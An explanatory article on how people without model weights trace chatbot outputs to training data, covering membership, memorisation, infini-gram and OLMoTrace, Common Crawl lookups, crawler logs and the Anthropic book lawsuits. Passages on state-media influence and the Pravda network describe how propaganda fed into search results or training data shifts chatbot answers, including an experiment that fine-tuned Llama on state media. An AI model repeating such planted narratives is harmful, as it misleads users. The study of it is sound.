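# How outsiders without access to model weights trace chatbot outputs to training data

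## What it means to trace an output to a source

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write by processing enormous collections of text. Tracing a chatbot's output means working out which of those texts, if any, a phrase, fact, stylistic habit or copied passage came from. Authors try this when they suspect that a company trained a model on their books, and journalists try it when a chatbot repeats a false story. Most of them can send prompts and read replies, but the company keeps private the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. A model that outsiders can use only in this way is called a closed model.

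Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Marnby, an invented English town, and gets the sentence "The clock on Marnby's corn exchange has run four minutes slow since 1887." A web search turns up a local history page with exactly those words. It is tempting to report that the chatbot got the sentence from the page, but that claim runs together four questions:

1. Does a matching text exist? Anyone who can search the web can answer this, or anyone who can search a corpus, meaning a large collection of text used, or possibly used, to train a model.
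2. Was the text in the training data? If it was, it is a member, and otherwise a non-member. Membership inference is the attempt to decide this from the model's behaviour.
3. Did the model memorise it? As Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, use the word, memorisation means that evidence of training on a particular text is recoverable from the model itself. The usual way to show it is extraction: getting the model to output the text word for word, or nearly so.
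4. Did the text cause the output? The influence of a document is the change in the output that adding it to the training data, or removing it, would bring about.

The answers to these questions can differ. If the history page went online in 2026 and the developer stopped collecting text in 2025, the chatbot's sentence matches the page, but the page is a non-member, meaning it was not in the training data. The page and the chatbot's output may both derive from an old guidebook. Alternatively, the page may have been in the training data, one among billions, and left no recoverable trace. If 300 tourism sites carry the sentence and the model completes it perfectly from the first five words, the model has memorised it, but deleting the history page would change nothing because the other 300 copies would remain. Conversely, if the only account of the clock was a German travel diary, the chatbot's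 English sentence matches no existing text, although the model would never have produced it without the diary.

The town council's repair report also gives the same four minutes, in different wording. It is a supporting document because it backs up what the sentence states, whether or not it helped produce the sentence. Training data attribution estimates which documents did help produce an output, and its standard tools, such as influence functions, normally need both the weights and the data.

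In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues needed a separate study for each of these questions. They first searched CulturaX, a public corpus, as a proxy corpus, meaning a substitute for a closed model's unknown training data. By comparing runs of five consecutive words (5-grams), they found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, 1.64% of the total, overlapped with media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. This overlap does not establish what any particular company trained on, so they gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models produced the expected second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they did for general web text. To test causation, the researchers trained Llama-2-13b, whose weights anyone can download, further on state media. With as few as 6,400 added documents,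 its answers to Chinese prompts were more pro-government than the unaltered model's nearly 80% of the time.

The last experiment provides causal evidence, but only about Llama. For commercial models, the researchers could only check for the pattern it predicts, and they found it. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Other differences between Chinese and English text could produce some of that gap.

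### Tokens, training and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict each token in a corpus from those before it. Post-training then turns the model into a chatbot, using example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for finding word-for-word matches in training data and lists the data used for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Pre-training used 4,575 billion tokens, a "mid-training" stage used 34 billion, and post-training used 1.6 billion, about 0.03% of the total. Post-training data can still matter a good deal for tracing an output, because a chatbot's manner of answering may come from examples that never appeared on any website.

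At every step the model gives each possible next token a probability. After "The clock has run four minutes" it might give "slow" 0.6, "fast" 0.3 and "late" 0.02. Researchers mostly work with the logarithms of these numbers, the log-probabilities, here −0.51, −1.20 and −3.91. The closer to zero, the more expected the token. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log-probability of a whole passage is the sum over its tokens:

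log P(x₁, …, xₙ) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A passage that the model has memorised tends to score close to zero per token. So does a cliché, or any text that is easy to guess, and this is why a test for membership can go wrong. The standard measure of that error is the false positive rate, the share of non-members that a test wrongly calls members:

- A test calls 50 of 1,000 articles members, though all 1,000 appeared after training ended: its false positive rate is 5%.
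- Run on 1,000 other articles, of which 20 really are members, the same test will wrongly flag about 49, so most of its hits will be false.

### Levels of access

How many of the four questions an investigator can take up depends on what the developer lets them see.

| Access | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat page | Typing prompts and reading replies, with the company's filters and default settings in place | Anyone |
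| Paid interface without log-probabilities | Sending thousands of prompts by program, and often control over settings such as randomness and reply length | Paying customers; the common case for leading closed models |
| Paid interface with log-probabilities | Seeing how probable each token of the reply was, and the likeliest alternatives | Paying customers, for some models and settings |
| Downloadable weights | Computing the log-probability of any text, inspecting the model's internals, training it further | Anyone with the hardware, for models such as Llama |
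| Weights and training data | Searching everything the model trained on, and retraining with documents removed | Anyone with the hardware, for fully open models such as OLMo; for closed models, the developer's staff |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for people who evaluate models for dangerous abilities: black-box (prompts and outputs), grey-box (some internal values, such as log-probabilities) and white-box (everything inside the model). None of these levels includes training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with source code and logs, since someone can have all of a model's weights and still not know what it learned from. According to the same report, outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data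 or model internals. So in early 2026, an evaluator invited in by a company was usually not much better able to trace an output than a journalist with a paid account.

Log-probabilities have become harder to get. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, wrote that none of the company's reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) had returned them since o1-preview. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 did return them with reasoning switched off, but the same request to GPT-5.4-mini failed. That request covered the tokens of the model's own reply, whereas many membership tests require scoring a passage that the investigator supplies. Companies have a commercial reason to limit access because, as Charnock and colleagues note, outsiders can use log-probabilities to work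 out a model's size and architecture.

### When the chatbot has just looked it up

All of this assumes that the sentence came from the model's weights. Many chatbots also search the web and add text from the resulting pages to the prompt before the model answers. A sentence about Marnby's clock may be copied from one of those pages, in which case it is no evidence about training, even though the reply can look the same as one produced from the weights.

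The most direct way to check whether a chatbot's sentence came from a web search is to switch search off and ask again. Some chat pages have a setting for this, and in most paid interfaces the model cannot search unless the customer adds a search tool. If the sentence keeps coming back without search, the weights are enough to produce it. If it disappears, a web page was probably the source. One attempt with search and one without are weak evidence, however, because replies vary by chance. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, reports that Mistral Large was asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and its answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence of it.

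A link to a specific article is a strong sign that the system retrieved something, but the absence of links is only a weak sign that it did not. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the text of each answer to work out its sources. Even when the system retrieves a page, that page may not account for what the answer asserts. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The number agreeing with the disputed claim changed little (10 and 13 of 34 in the two conditions), although GDI considers the sample too small to show a difference.

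A claim also cannot have come from training if the only pages carrying it are newer than the model's training data. For example, Claude attributed the Volnoye claim to Russian state media reports of 19 July 2026, which a model trained only on earlier text could not have learned from. If an older page carries the claim, its date doesn't settle the question, because the system could have learned from the page in training or fetched it when answering.

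### The Pravda network

The best-known argument about where chatbots get their falsehoods depends on this confusion between search and training. Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, estimates that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on false stories the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. In another 48.2% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the material as disinformation, and the remaining answers were inconclusive.

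Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was flooding "search results and web crawlers". This covers both live search and the collection of training data, and the audit did not separate the two. Seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, and these citations point towards search. The practice nonetheless became known as "LLM grooming", a phrase that suggests changing the model itself.

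In an academic reply published in October 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The Pravda citations came almost entirely from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had never covered. They argued that the cause was data voids, subjects on which a search finds little except unreliable pages, and that there was little sign of grooming.

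This explanation of the search results is persuasive, but it barely addresses training. The researchers left every chatbot on its default settings, and according to their *Additional methodological details appendix*, each one could search the web and determined when to do so. A model that had learned Pravda's stories in training could repeat them without citing anything, so counting citations would miss it. A Lawfare article also points out that data voids and manipulation are compatible, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but think it unlikely here because Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

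Larger audits followed in 2026, and the rates they found depend heavily on the questions asked. GDI, which chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, found contested or false claims in about 70% of answers from both models it tested. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, asked five models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to questions about Kremlin narratives aligned with those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

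Data voids do not explain everything, however. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a NATO StratCom centre study from November, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Russian-language answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of cases, compared with 4.0% for Latvian, and such sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of those citations, far fewer than openly Russian state media and institutions. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) puts the share of Russian-language answers citing such sources at 57.5% for Gemini and 16.8% for OpenAI's search service. Greene and Shapiro, by contrast, report that Gemini does not cite Kremlin domains. The StratCom list also included outlets that merely follow Kremlin narratives, such as the Latvian site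 bb.lv, which may explain much of the disagreement.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages, not to a coordinated campaign. It is still unknown whether Pravda's articles also entered the training data and changed what any model writes with search switched off. Propastop notes that the StratCom study did not fully investigate this.

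## Searching public text collections for matching phrases

If a chatbot keeps producing a sentence with web search switched off, the next step is to look for that sentence in text the model could have learned from. Google is a poor tool for this. Liu and colleagues point out that commercial search engines may drop results for efficiency or profit. Their indexes also change with the web, whereas a model learned from a fixed collection. An investigator needs an exact count of a phrase in a known corpus. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so the main tools sort the corpus in advance.

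### Suffix arrays

A suffix array is a list of every position in a text, arranged in the alphabetical order of what follows each position. Take a corpus of one sentence, "the clock is slow and the clock is old", and number its words from 1 to 9. A suffix is everything from one position to the end, so the sentence has nine suffixes. In alphabetical order they are:

| Rank | Starts at word | Suffix |
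|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | and the clock is old |
| 2 | 7 | clock is old |
| 3 | 2 | clock is slow and the clock is old |
| 4 | 8 | is old |
| 5 | 3 | is slow and the clock is old |
| 6 | 9 | old |
| 7 | 4 | slow and the clock is old |
| 8 | 6 | the clock is old |
| 9 | 1 | the clock is slow and the clock is old |

The middle column (5, 7, 2, 8, 3, 9, 4, 6, 1) is the suffix array. The computer stores only these numbers and the original sentence, since it can read any suffix by jumping to its starting word.

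To find "clock is", the program looks at the middle of the list, rank 5, which begins with "is slow". "Clock is" comes earlier in the alphabet, so the program skips rank 5 and everything after it. It then looks at the middle of what remains, rank 2, and finds a match. Because the list is alphabetical, any other occurrence must be next to this one. Ranks 2 and 3 both match, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 7 and 2. Each step halves the list, so doubling the corpus adds only one step. A list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps.

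A single search finds the longest match from any given starting point, even when the full phrase isn't in the text. "Clock is wrong", for example, would fall between ranks 3 and 4, and the suffix that shares the most opening words with it must be one of those two neighbours. The suffix at rank 3 shares "clock is" and the one at rank 4 shares nothing, so the longest match beginning at "clock" is two words.

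Infini-gram, a public search engine, applies this method to very large corpora. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), the dissertation of its main developer, reports the storage and time required. Each token takes two bytes, and its entry in the suffix array takes five more, so the index is 3.5 times the size of the tokenised text. Indexing RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took about two days on one machine with 128 processors and needed 10 terabytes of disk. After that, counting a phrase of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. A plain table of every five-token phrase in a corpus that size would fill 28 terabytes and could not be used to count longer phrases.

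### How OLMoTrace works

OLMoTrace extends infini-gram from single phrases to whole replies. It covers Ai2's fully open OLMo models, whose training data is public. A visitor to Ai2's Playground website asks OLMo a question and clicks a button. The tool then highlights parts of the reply that occur word for word in the training data and lists documents that contain them.

The tool first finds the maximal matching spans. A span is a run of tokens in the reply. It matches if it occurs in the training data, starts and ends at word boundaries, and has no full stop or line break except at its end. A match is maximal if it isn't part of a longer match. Suppose the toy sentence were the whole training data and a model replied "the clock is slow today". The longest match starting from "the" is "the clock is slow". The longest starting from "clock" is "clock is slow", which the tool discards because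 the first match contains it. A reply of 458 tokens has about 105,000 possible spans, but the tool needs only one search for each starting point, and it runs these searches in parallel.

Many of the matches are short or ordinary, so the second step keeps only the least probable. For each span the tool multiplies the frequencies of its tokens, a product that Liu and colleagues call the span unigram probability:

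span unigram probability = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ)

The tool gives each span a unigram score by multiplying together each token's share of all training tokens. The score shrinks as a span gets longer or its words get rarer. Eight tokens that each make up 1 in 100 of the data score 10⁻¹⁶, while four tokens that each make up 1 in 100,000 score 10⁻²⁰, so the tool ranks the shorter span higher. It keeps a number of spans equal to 5% of the reply's token count, or 23 spans for a reply of 458 tokens. The kept spans average 10.4 tokens each. The developers first ranked spans by length alone, and the top document in the final list was relevant 57.1% of the time. This rose to 64.3% after they switched to the unigram score.

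In the third step, the tool retrieves up to ten snippets of training text for each span. If the span occurs more than ten times, it picks ten at random. If 300 tourism sites had carried the sentence about Marnby's clock, the user would see only ten of them.

The fourth step merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and snippets from the same document into one entry. This makes the screen easier to read but can mislead. If overlapping spans come from different documents, the combined highlight can be longer than any passage that appears word for word in the training data.

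Finally, the tool ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document matches a query:

BM25(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avg)]

IDF(q) = log[(N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5)]

The sum runs over the words q of the query Q. The number of times q occurs in document D is f(q, D), |D| is the document's length, and avg is the average length in the collection. N is the number of documents, and n(q) is the number that contain q. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. Among 100 documents, a word found in two of them has a weight of 3.67, and one found in 40 has a weight of 0.40. The rest of the formula makes each further repetition of a word add less to the score. With k₁ at a typical value of 1.5, ten occurrences in a document of average length count only 2.2 times as much as one. The setting b,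 often 0.75, controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents.

OLMoTrace uses BM25 to rank the documents it has just retrieved, with those documents as the collection and the user's question plus the whole reply as the query. BM25 ignores word order, so the ranking reflects whether a document shares the conversation's vocabulary, and hence probably its topic. A document can therefore rank last even if it contains a long exact match.

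### Speed and relevance

Liu and colleagues timed the tool on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use. It took an average of 4.46 seconds per reply to find the spans and retrieve matching documents from a collection of 3.2 billion, totaling 4.6 trillion tokens. According to Liu's dissertation, 96.7% of the retrieved documents came from pre-training data and 2.4% from post-training data. Post-training data makes up only about 0.03% of the tokens, so it supplied far more than its share of the matches.

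To test the ranking, an expert scored the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o scored the same results a little lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, but mostly agreed with the expert (a rank correlation of 0.73). The developers then tuned the tool using GPT-4o's scores, and the final version averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five.

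Those last two figures come from the same judge that guided the tuning, so they may slightly overstate the tool's performance. Even at face value, they are modest. Only 63.3% of first documents scored 2 or 3, so in more than a third of conversations the first document was off topic or only broadly related.

### Matches that arise by chance

Some phrases will match a corpus of this size by accident. If words occurred independently of one another, multiplying the span unigram probability by the number of tokens in the corpus would give the expected number of matches:

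expected matches = N × p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ)

The number of times a phrase would match by chance can be estimated by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens together, then multiplying by the number of tokens in the collection. In a collection of 4.6 trillion tokens, a phrase of five tokens that each have a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has about 0.005 expected matches, so a match is unlikely to occur by chance. If each token instead has a frequency of 1 in 100, the expected number is about 460. Both phrases are five tokens long, so a fixed length cutoff can't reliably distinguish copied phrases from coincidental matches.

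Real text matches much more often than this calculation suggests, because words depend on the words before them. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation reports that "University of Washington", which is three tokens long, occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama. Suppose, generously, that "of" makes up one token in 50 and each of the other two words one in 5,000. If the words were independent, the phrase would occur about 1,100 times, roughly one 2,000th of the actual count. The correct calculation multiplies each token's probability given the tokens before it, and "Washington" is far more likely after "University of" than it is in general. Grammar, names, proverbs, legal notices and copying between websites all have this effect.

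Liu measured how common such matches are in human writing. He compared documents from the Pile, another public corpus, with a separate 360-billion-token part of it, after removing documents from that part that overlapped heavily with the test documents. For each token, he found the longest run of tokens immediately before it that also occurred in the larger part. This run was at least four tokens long for more than 90% of tokens, and the median was six. People therefore often write six-token sequences that already exist elsewhere without copying them. OLMo's training data is more than twelve times as large, so chance matches there should be even longer.

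Matches also tend to continue once they start. When Liu used the longest matching run to guess the next token in the human text, the guess was right 47% of the time, and more than 75% of the time if the run was at least 15 tokens long. So the sixteenth matching token is much weaker evidence than the formula for independent words implies.

A better way to judge a match is to compare the chatbot's text with similar text by people. Tuhin Chakrabarty's research group did this with novels, using infini-gram and Google Books. According to Ai2, the group compared the 200 highest-earning self-published books on Amazon that had substantial amounts of text flagged by a detector as AI-written with the 200 highest-earning that did not. The AI-heavy books contained 4.4 percentage points more rare expressions from existing books. The gap was 22.5 points when they were compared with prize-winning or nominated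 literature, but popular fiction reuses stock phrases whoever writes it, so the smaller figure is the fairer estimate of what AI adds. Even that gap shows only that AI-heavy books reuse more wording, not where any particular phrase came from.

### Tools available to outsiders

OLMoTrace handles replies that OLMo models write in the Playground. Someone with a sentence from ChatGPT or Claude has to search a proxy corpus instead, usually by entering phrases one at a time.

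| Tool | What it searches | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | The training data of the OLMo model that wrote the reply | Highlighted matches and documents |
| infini-gram | OLMo 2's training data, DCLM-baseline, Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile, C4 | Exact counts and documents |
| infini-gram mini | The Pile, DCLM-baseline, and web snapshots from January to July 2025 | Exact counts and documents, more slowly |
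| What's In My Big Data | 35 terabytes of text | Exact matches |
| Infini-News | A news corpus, filtered by year of collection if the user wishes | Counts and positions of matches |
| Newspapers' lookup pages | Lists of books or websites in a corpus | Whether a given author or site is there |

Infini-gram is the most useful of these for searching for a single phrase. Its corpora range from about 200 billion tokens for C4, a filtered collection of web pages, to 4.6 trillion for OLMo 2's training data. Anyone can use it through a web page or an API, and by October 2025 it had processed more than 800 million API queries. Its documentation lists no corpus for Olmo 3, the next generation of Ai2's models, but OLMoTrace works with Olmo 3 in the Playground. The programmer Simon Willison tried that combination in November 2025, and Ai2 later added Olmo 3.1. On 30 November 2026, Ai2's website still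 linked to the Playground and directed readers to the infini-gram study of novels.

Exact matching causes some errors that are easy to miss. A capital letter or a different kind of apostrophe can prevent a match. Infini-gram also matches whole tokens, so a search for "a" counts the word, not the letter. It can combine phrases with AND, but by default it counts them only where they occur within 100 tokens of each other. If either phrase occurs more than 50,000 times, it checks only a random sample of documents. According to the documentation, a search for "birds AND oil" might return zero for this reason, even though both words are common.

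Common Crawl, the largest source of training text, is an archive of web snapshots that holds about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of text, and a suffix array for all of it would take several petabytes more. Infini-gram mini saves space by using a compressed relative of the suffix array, the FM-index. Going down the table of suffixes above and writing out the word before each one gives "slow, the, the, clock, clock, is, is, and", with nothing for the last suffix because it starts the sentence. This reordering, called the Burrows–Wheeler transform, puts repeated words next to each other, which makes the text easy to compress, and a program can reconstruct the original order from it. Infini-gram mini does the same with individual bytes instead of words and stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. Its index is 44% of the size of the text. Liu and his co-developers indexed 83 terabytes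 in the equivalent of 99 days on one machine. A query takes about a second, because the program has to reconstruct the parts it left out.

What's In My Big Data, by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, is older and runs on ElasticSearch, a commercial search engine. Liu says its index is about twice the size of the text and considers ElasticSearch too expensive for the largest corpora. Infini-News, a newer tool hosted by the University of Graz, has a filter by year that can help show when a phrase entered the news.

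Journalists have built simpler tools, including The Atlantic's searchable list of authors in Books3, a collection of pirated books, and The Washington Post's equivalent for the websites in C4. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes Books3 as a common pre-training dataset. Digi.no's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* (2026) reports that a team from BI Norwegian Business School and OsloMet searched Books3 and found 27 Norwegian authors whose books had been published in Norway, including Jo Nesbø and Vigdis Hjorth. Authors can use these lists to check whether their books are in a corpus, but establishing whether a particular company trained on it requires separate evidence, such as court records or the company's own papers.

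### Why a match can mislead

Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that the documents OLMoTrace retrieves caused the output, or even that they support it. Two of their examples show why. In one, OLMo writes a story in the style of Tolkien that contains "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool finds the phrase in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The line is famous from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, and many pages quote it, so the model could have learned it without that piece. In the other, OLMo solves a problem from a mathematics competition, and one line of its working, which calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in the post-training data. The match would look the same whether the model memorised that line or learned the method from thousands of other problems and wrote the line in the usual notation.

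Stock phrases are the most common false lead. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), Willison describes asking Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself. It falsely wrote that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. When he ran OLMoTrace to find the source, one of the phrases it highlighted was "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a page about a man named Matt Hall. None of the documents Willison saw had anything to do with him.

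The second step of the method causes this failure. The span unigram probability treats words as independent, so a stock eight-word phrase found in thousands of biographies gets a very low probability and counts as distinctive. The false claims in the biography, meanwhile, may have no verbatim source. An investigator can avoid part of the problem by using infini-gram to check how often a phrase occurs before treating it as a clue. For the Marnby sentence, "has run four minutes slow since 1887" would be a better search than "the clock on the corn exchange", which could describe a clock in many towns.

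Paraphrase and translation cause the opposite error, where the search finds nothing although a source exists, as with the German diary about Marnby's clock. An investigator can translate the sentence and try several wordings, but there are too many possible wordings to try them all. Phrase search works even less well for habits, such as the tendency of several chatbots to name a lighthouse keeper Elias, because a habit shows up across many replies and need not involve a fixed phrase.

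If a phrase that a chatbot often uses turns up on a recent web page, the phrase may have come from a chatbot in the first place. The web snapshots in infini-gram mini carry this risk because they date from 2025, when chatbots had been producing web pages for more than two years. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a proxy corpus that largely avoids the problem. It holds about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, including scientific papers, Reddit discussions, self-published fiction and news. Wherever possible, the researchers restricted these sources to text written by December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release. However, text that old cannot contain anything a model learned from later events.

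OLMo's index covers all its training data, so if a correctly entered phrase has no match, that exact wording was not in the data and the model must have put it together from other material. For a closed model, finding no match in a proxy corpus is only weak evidence that the model did not train on the phrase, because its training data may include text the proxy lacks. Liu notes that public pre-training corpora typically contain 3 to 15 trillion tokens, while models often train on tens of trillions. The seven snapshots in infini-gram mini amount to 65 terabytes, or about 6.5% of Common Crawl. Companies also run their own web crawlers and scan printed books, and their post-training examples may never have been online.

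## Finding out which text collections a developer used

A match in a proxy corpus is evidence about a closed model only if the model's developer trained on that corpus or collected the same pages some other way. Suppose infini-gram finds the sentence about Marnby's clock in C4. The page is a plausible source for a model trained on C4, but if the developer never used C4, the match shows only that the sentence was on the web in April 2019, when C4's pages were collected. To find out what a company used, an investigator can check the company's publications, web archives, server logs, lawsuits and the disclosures that some laws now require.

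### What developers publish

OpenAI used to publish its sources. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, listed the whole pre-training mix:

| Source | Tokens collected | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% |
| WebText2 (pages that Reddit users had linked to) | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% |
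| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

Each source's share of GPT-3's training data doesn't match its token count because OpenAI drew more often on the sources it considered better. It trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than it had collected. Training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered only 44% of the filtered Common Crawl text. The Mozilla report *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) puts Common Crawl at over 80% of GPT-3's tokens. That is correct for the text OpenAI collected, but Common Crawl made up 60% of the text used in training.

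Even "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, described Books1 and Books2 only as book corpora from the internet, so a novelist could not tell from it whether her novel was in either. Later papers often contained less detail. Baack found no information about training data for GPT-4 or Llama 2. Of the 47 text-generating models he reviewed, published between 2019 and October 2023, at least 30 had used some filtered version of Common Crawl. From this, an outsider can reasonably guess, but not confirm, that an undocumented model used it too.

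### Common Crawl

Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit, has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. By mid-2023 its archive held about 9.5 petabytes, including the pages' code as well as their text, but much of the web is missing. According to Baack, the crawler prioritises sites that many other sites link to, English is heavily overrepresented, and the archive holds no complete copy of any site. Some sites, including Facebook and The New York Times, block the crawler from most or all of their pages.

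Anyone can check whether a particular page is in the archive:

1. Open the index on Common Crawl's website and choose a snapshot. The names give the year and week, so CC-MAIN-2019-18 is the April 2019 snapshot from which Google built C4.
2. Enter the page's address. An asterisk after the site's name brings up every page captured from that site.
3. Read the record. It gives the time of capture to the second, a status code (200 means that the page loaded normally), a fingerprint of the content, and the page's position in a named archive file.
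4. Download that part of the file and look for the sentence. The site's owner may have added it after the capture.

Each Common Crawl snapshot has its own index, so an investigator has to search each relevant period separately. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a match. For example, The New York Times pressed Common Crawl to remove its articles after developers had already used the archive, so a search today may not show what a developer could download in 2020.

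A hit shows that the page was available to anyone who used that snapshot. Developers filter Common Crawl before training on it, though, so the page may have been removed. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and kept 570 gigabytes, using a program that scored pages by their resemblance to text OpenAI considered good. Google used cruder rules for C4, removing every line that did not end in a punctuation mark and every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. The obscenity rule would probably have removed a history page that mentioned Marnby's Cock Inn.

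Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, also makes tracing harder. C4 keeps only one copy of any run of three sentences that occurs more than once. If 300 tourism sites carry the same paragraph about the clock, the surviving copy could be from any of them, and the history page may remain in C4 without that paragraph. The model would then have learned the sentence from a different page than the one the investigator found. If the developer used a public filtered version such as C4, the investigator can search it directly, but outsiders cannot do this when a company does its own filtering. Most developers in Baack's review used versions that others had published.

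### Crawler logs

Many companies also collect pages with their own crawlers, and the server logs of the websites they visit normally record each request's time, the page requested, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor gives. OpenAI's crawler for training data identifies itself as GPTBot, Anthropic's as ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's as CCBot. OpenAI uses other names when it fetches pages for search or to answer a user's question, so a log can help show which visits may have been for training. A crawler can give a false name, however, so investigators need to check the network address against those the company publishes.

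If Marnby's local history society finds in its server log that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, fetched its page in March 2025, it has good evidence that OpenAI obtained the text that month. The society still can't tell whether OpenAI kept the page after filtering or which model, if any, trained on it. If the log shows no visit, OpenAI may still have trained on the page, because it could have got the text from Common Crawl or a data supplier. A journalist also needs the site owner's help to see the log, and many owners delete old entries.

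### What the book lawsuits revealed

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal records that outsiders would not otherwise see. Two rulings from June 2025 describe how Anthropic and Meta obtained books from shadow libraries, websites that offer copyrighted works for free without permission.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic had collected books. In early 2021 it downloaded Books3, which contained 196,640 books. That June it downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, and in July 2022 at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Anthropic stored all these files in a central library, from which engineers chose different subsets to train different models. They could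 also remove duplicates before training.

Alsup wrote that "not every book Anthropic pirated was used to train LLMs", but he found that at least one book by each of the three authors who sued had been copied from Anthropic's library and used to train a model. His order does not identify which books were used to train which models. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet showing what was in its training mixes, then took it back, and the two sides were still arguing over it when he ruled.

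The court approved a $1.5 billion settlement of the case in July 2026. The headline of ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) described the books as "used to train the Claude chatbot". But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training corpus of any language model the company had released commercially.

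The 2025 ruling cites evidence that Anthropic trained models on at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi. This appears to contradict Anthropic's statement, but both can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially. The court quoted the statement without testing it, and the statement does not cover Books3 or the scanned books. Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* was in LibGen and PiLiMi, but Anthropic also scanned a printed copy. Evidence that a Claude model had learned the novel's text would therefore not show that the text came from a pirated file.

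Authors can search for their books on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, which lists the 482,460 works that the settlement covers. A listing is strong evidence that Anthropic downloaded the book from LibGen or PiLiMi, but not that any model trained on it. A book's absence is only weak evidence that Anthropic didn't download it. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* explains that the list is much shorter than the seven million downloads because many files were duplicates or not books, and many titles weren't registered with the US Copyright Office. The original files may not be available for later checks because Anthropic must destroy them unless it has a legal duty to preserve them, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

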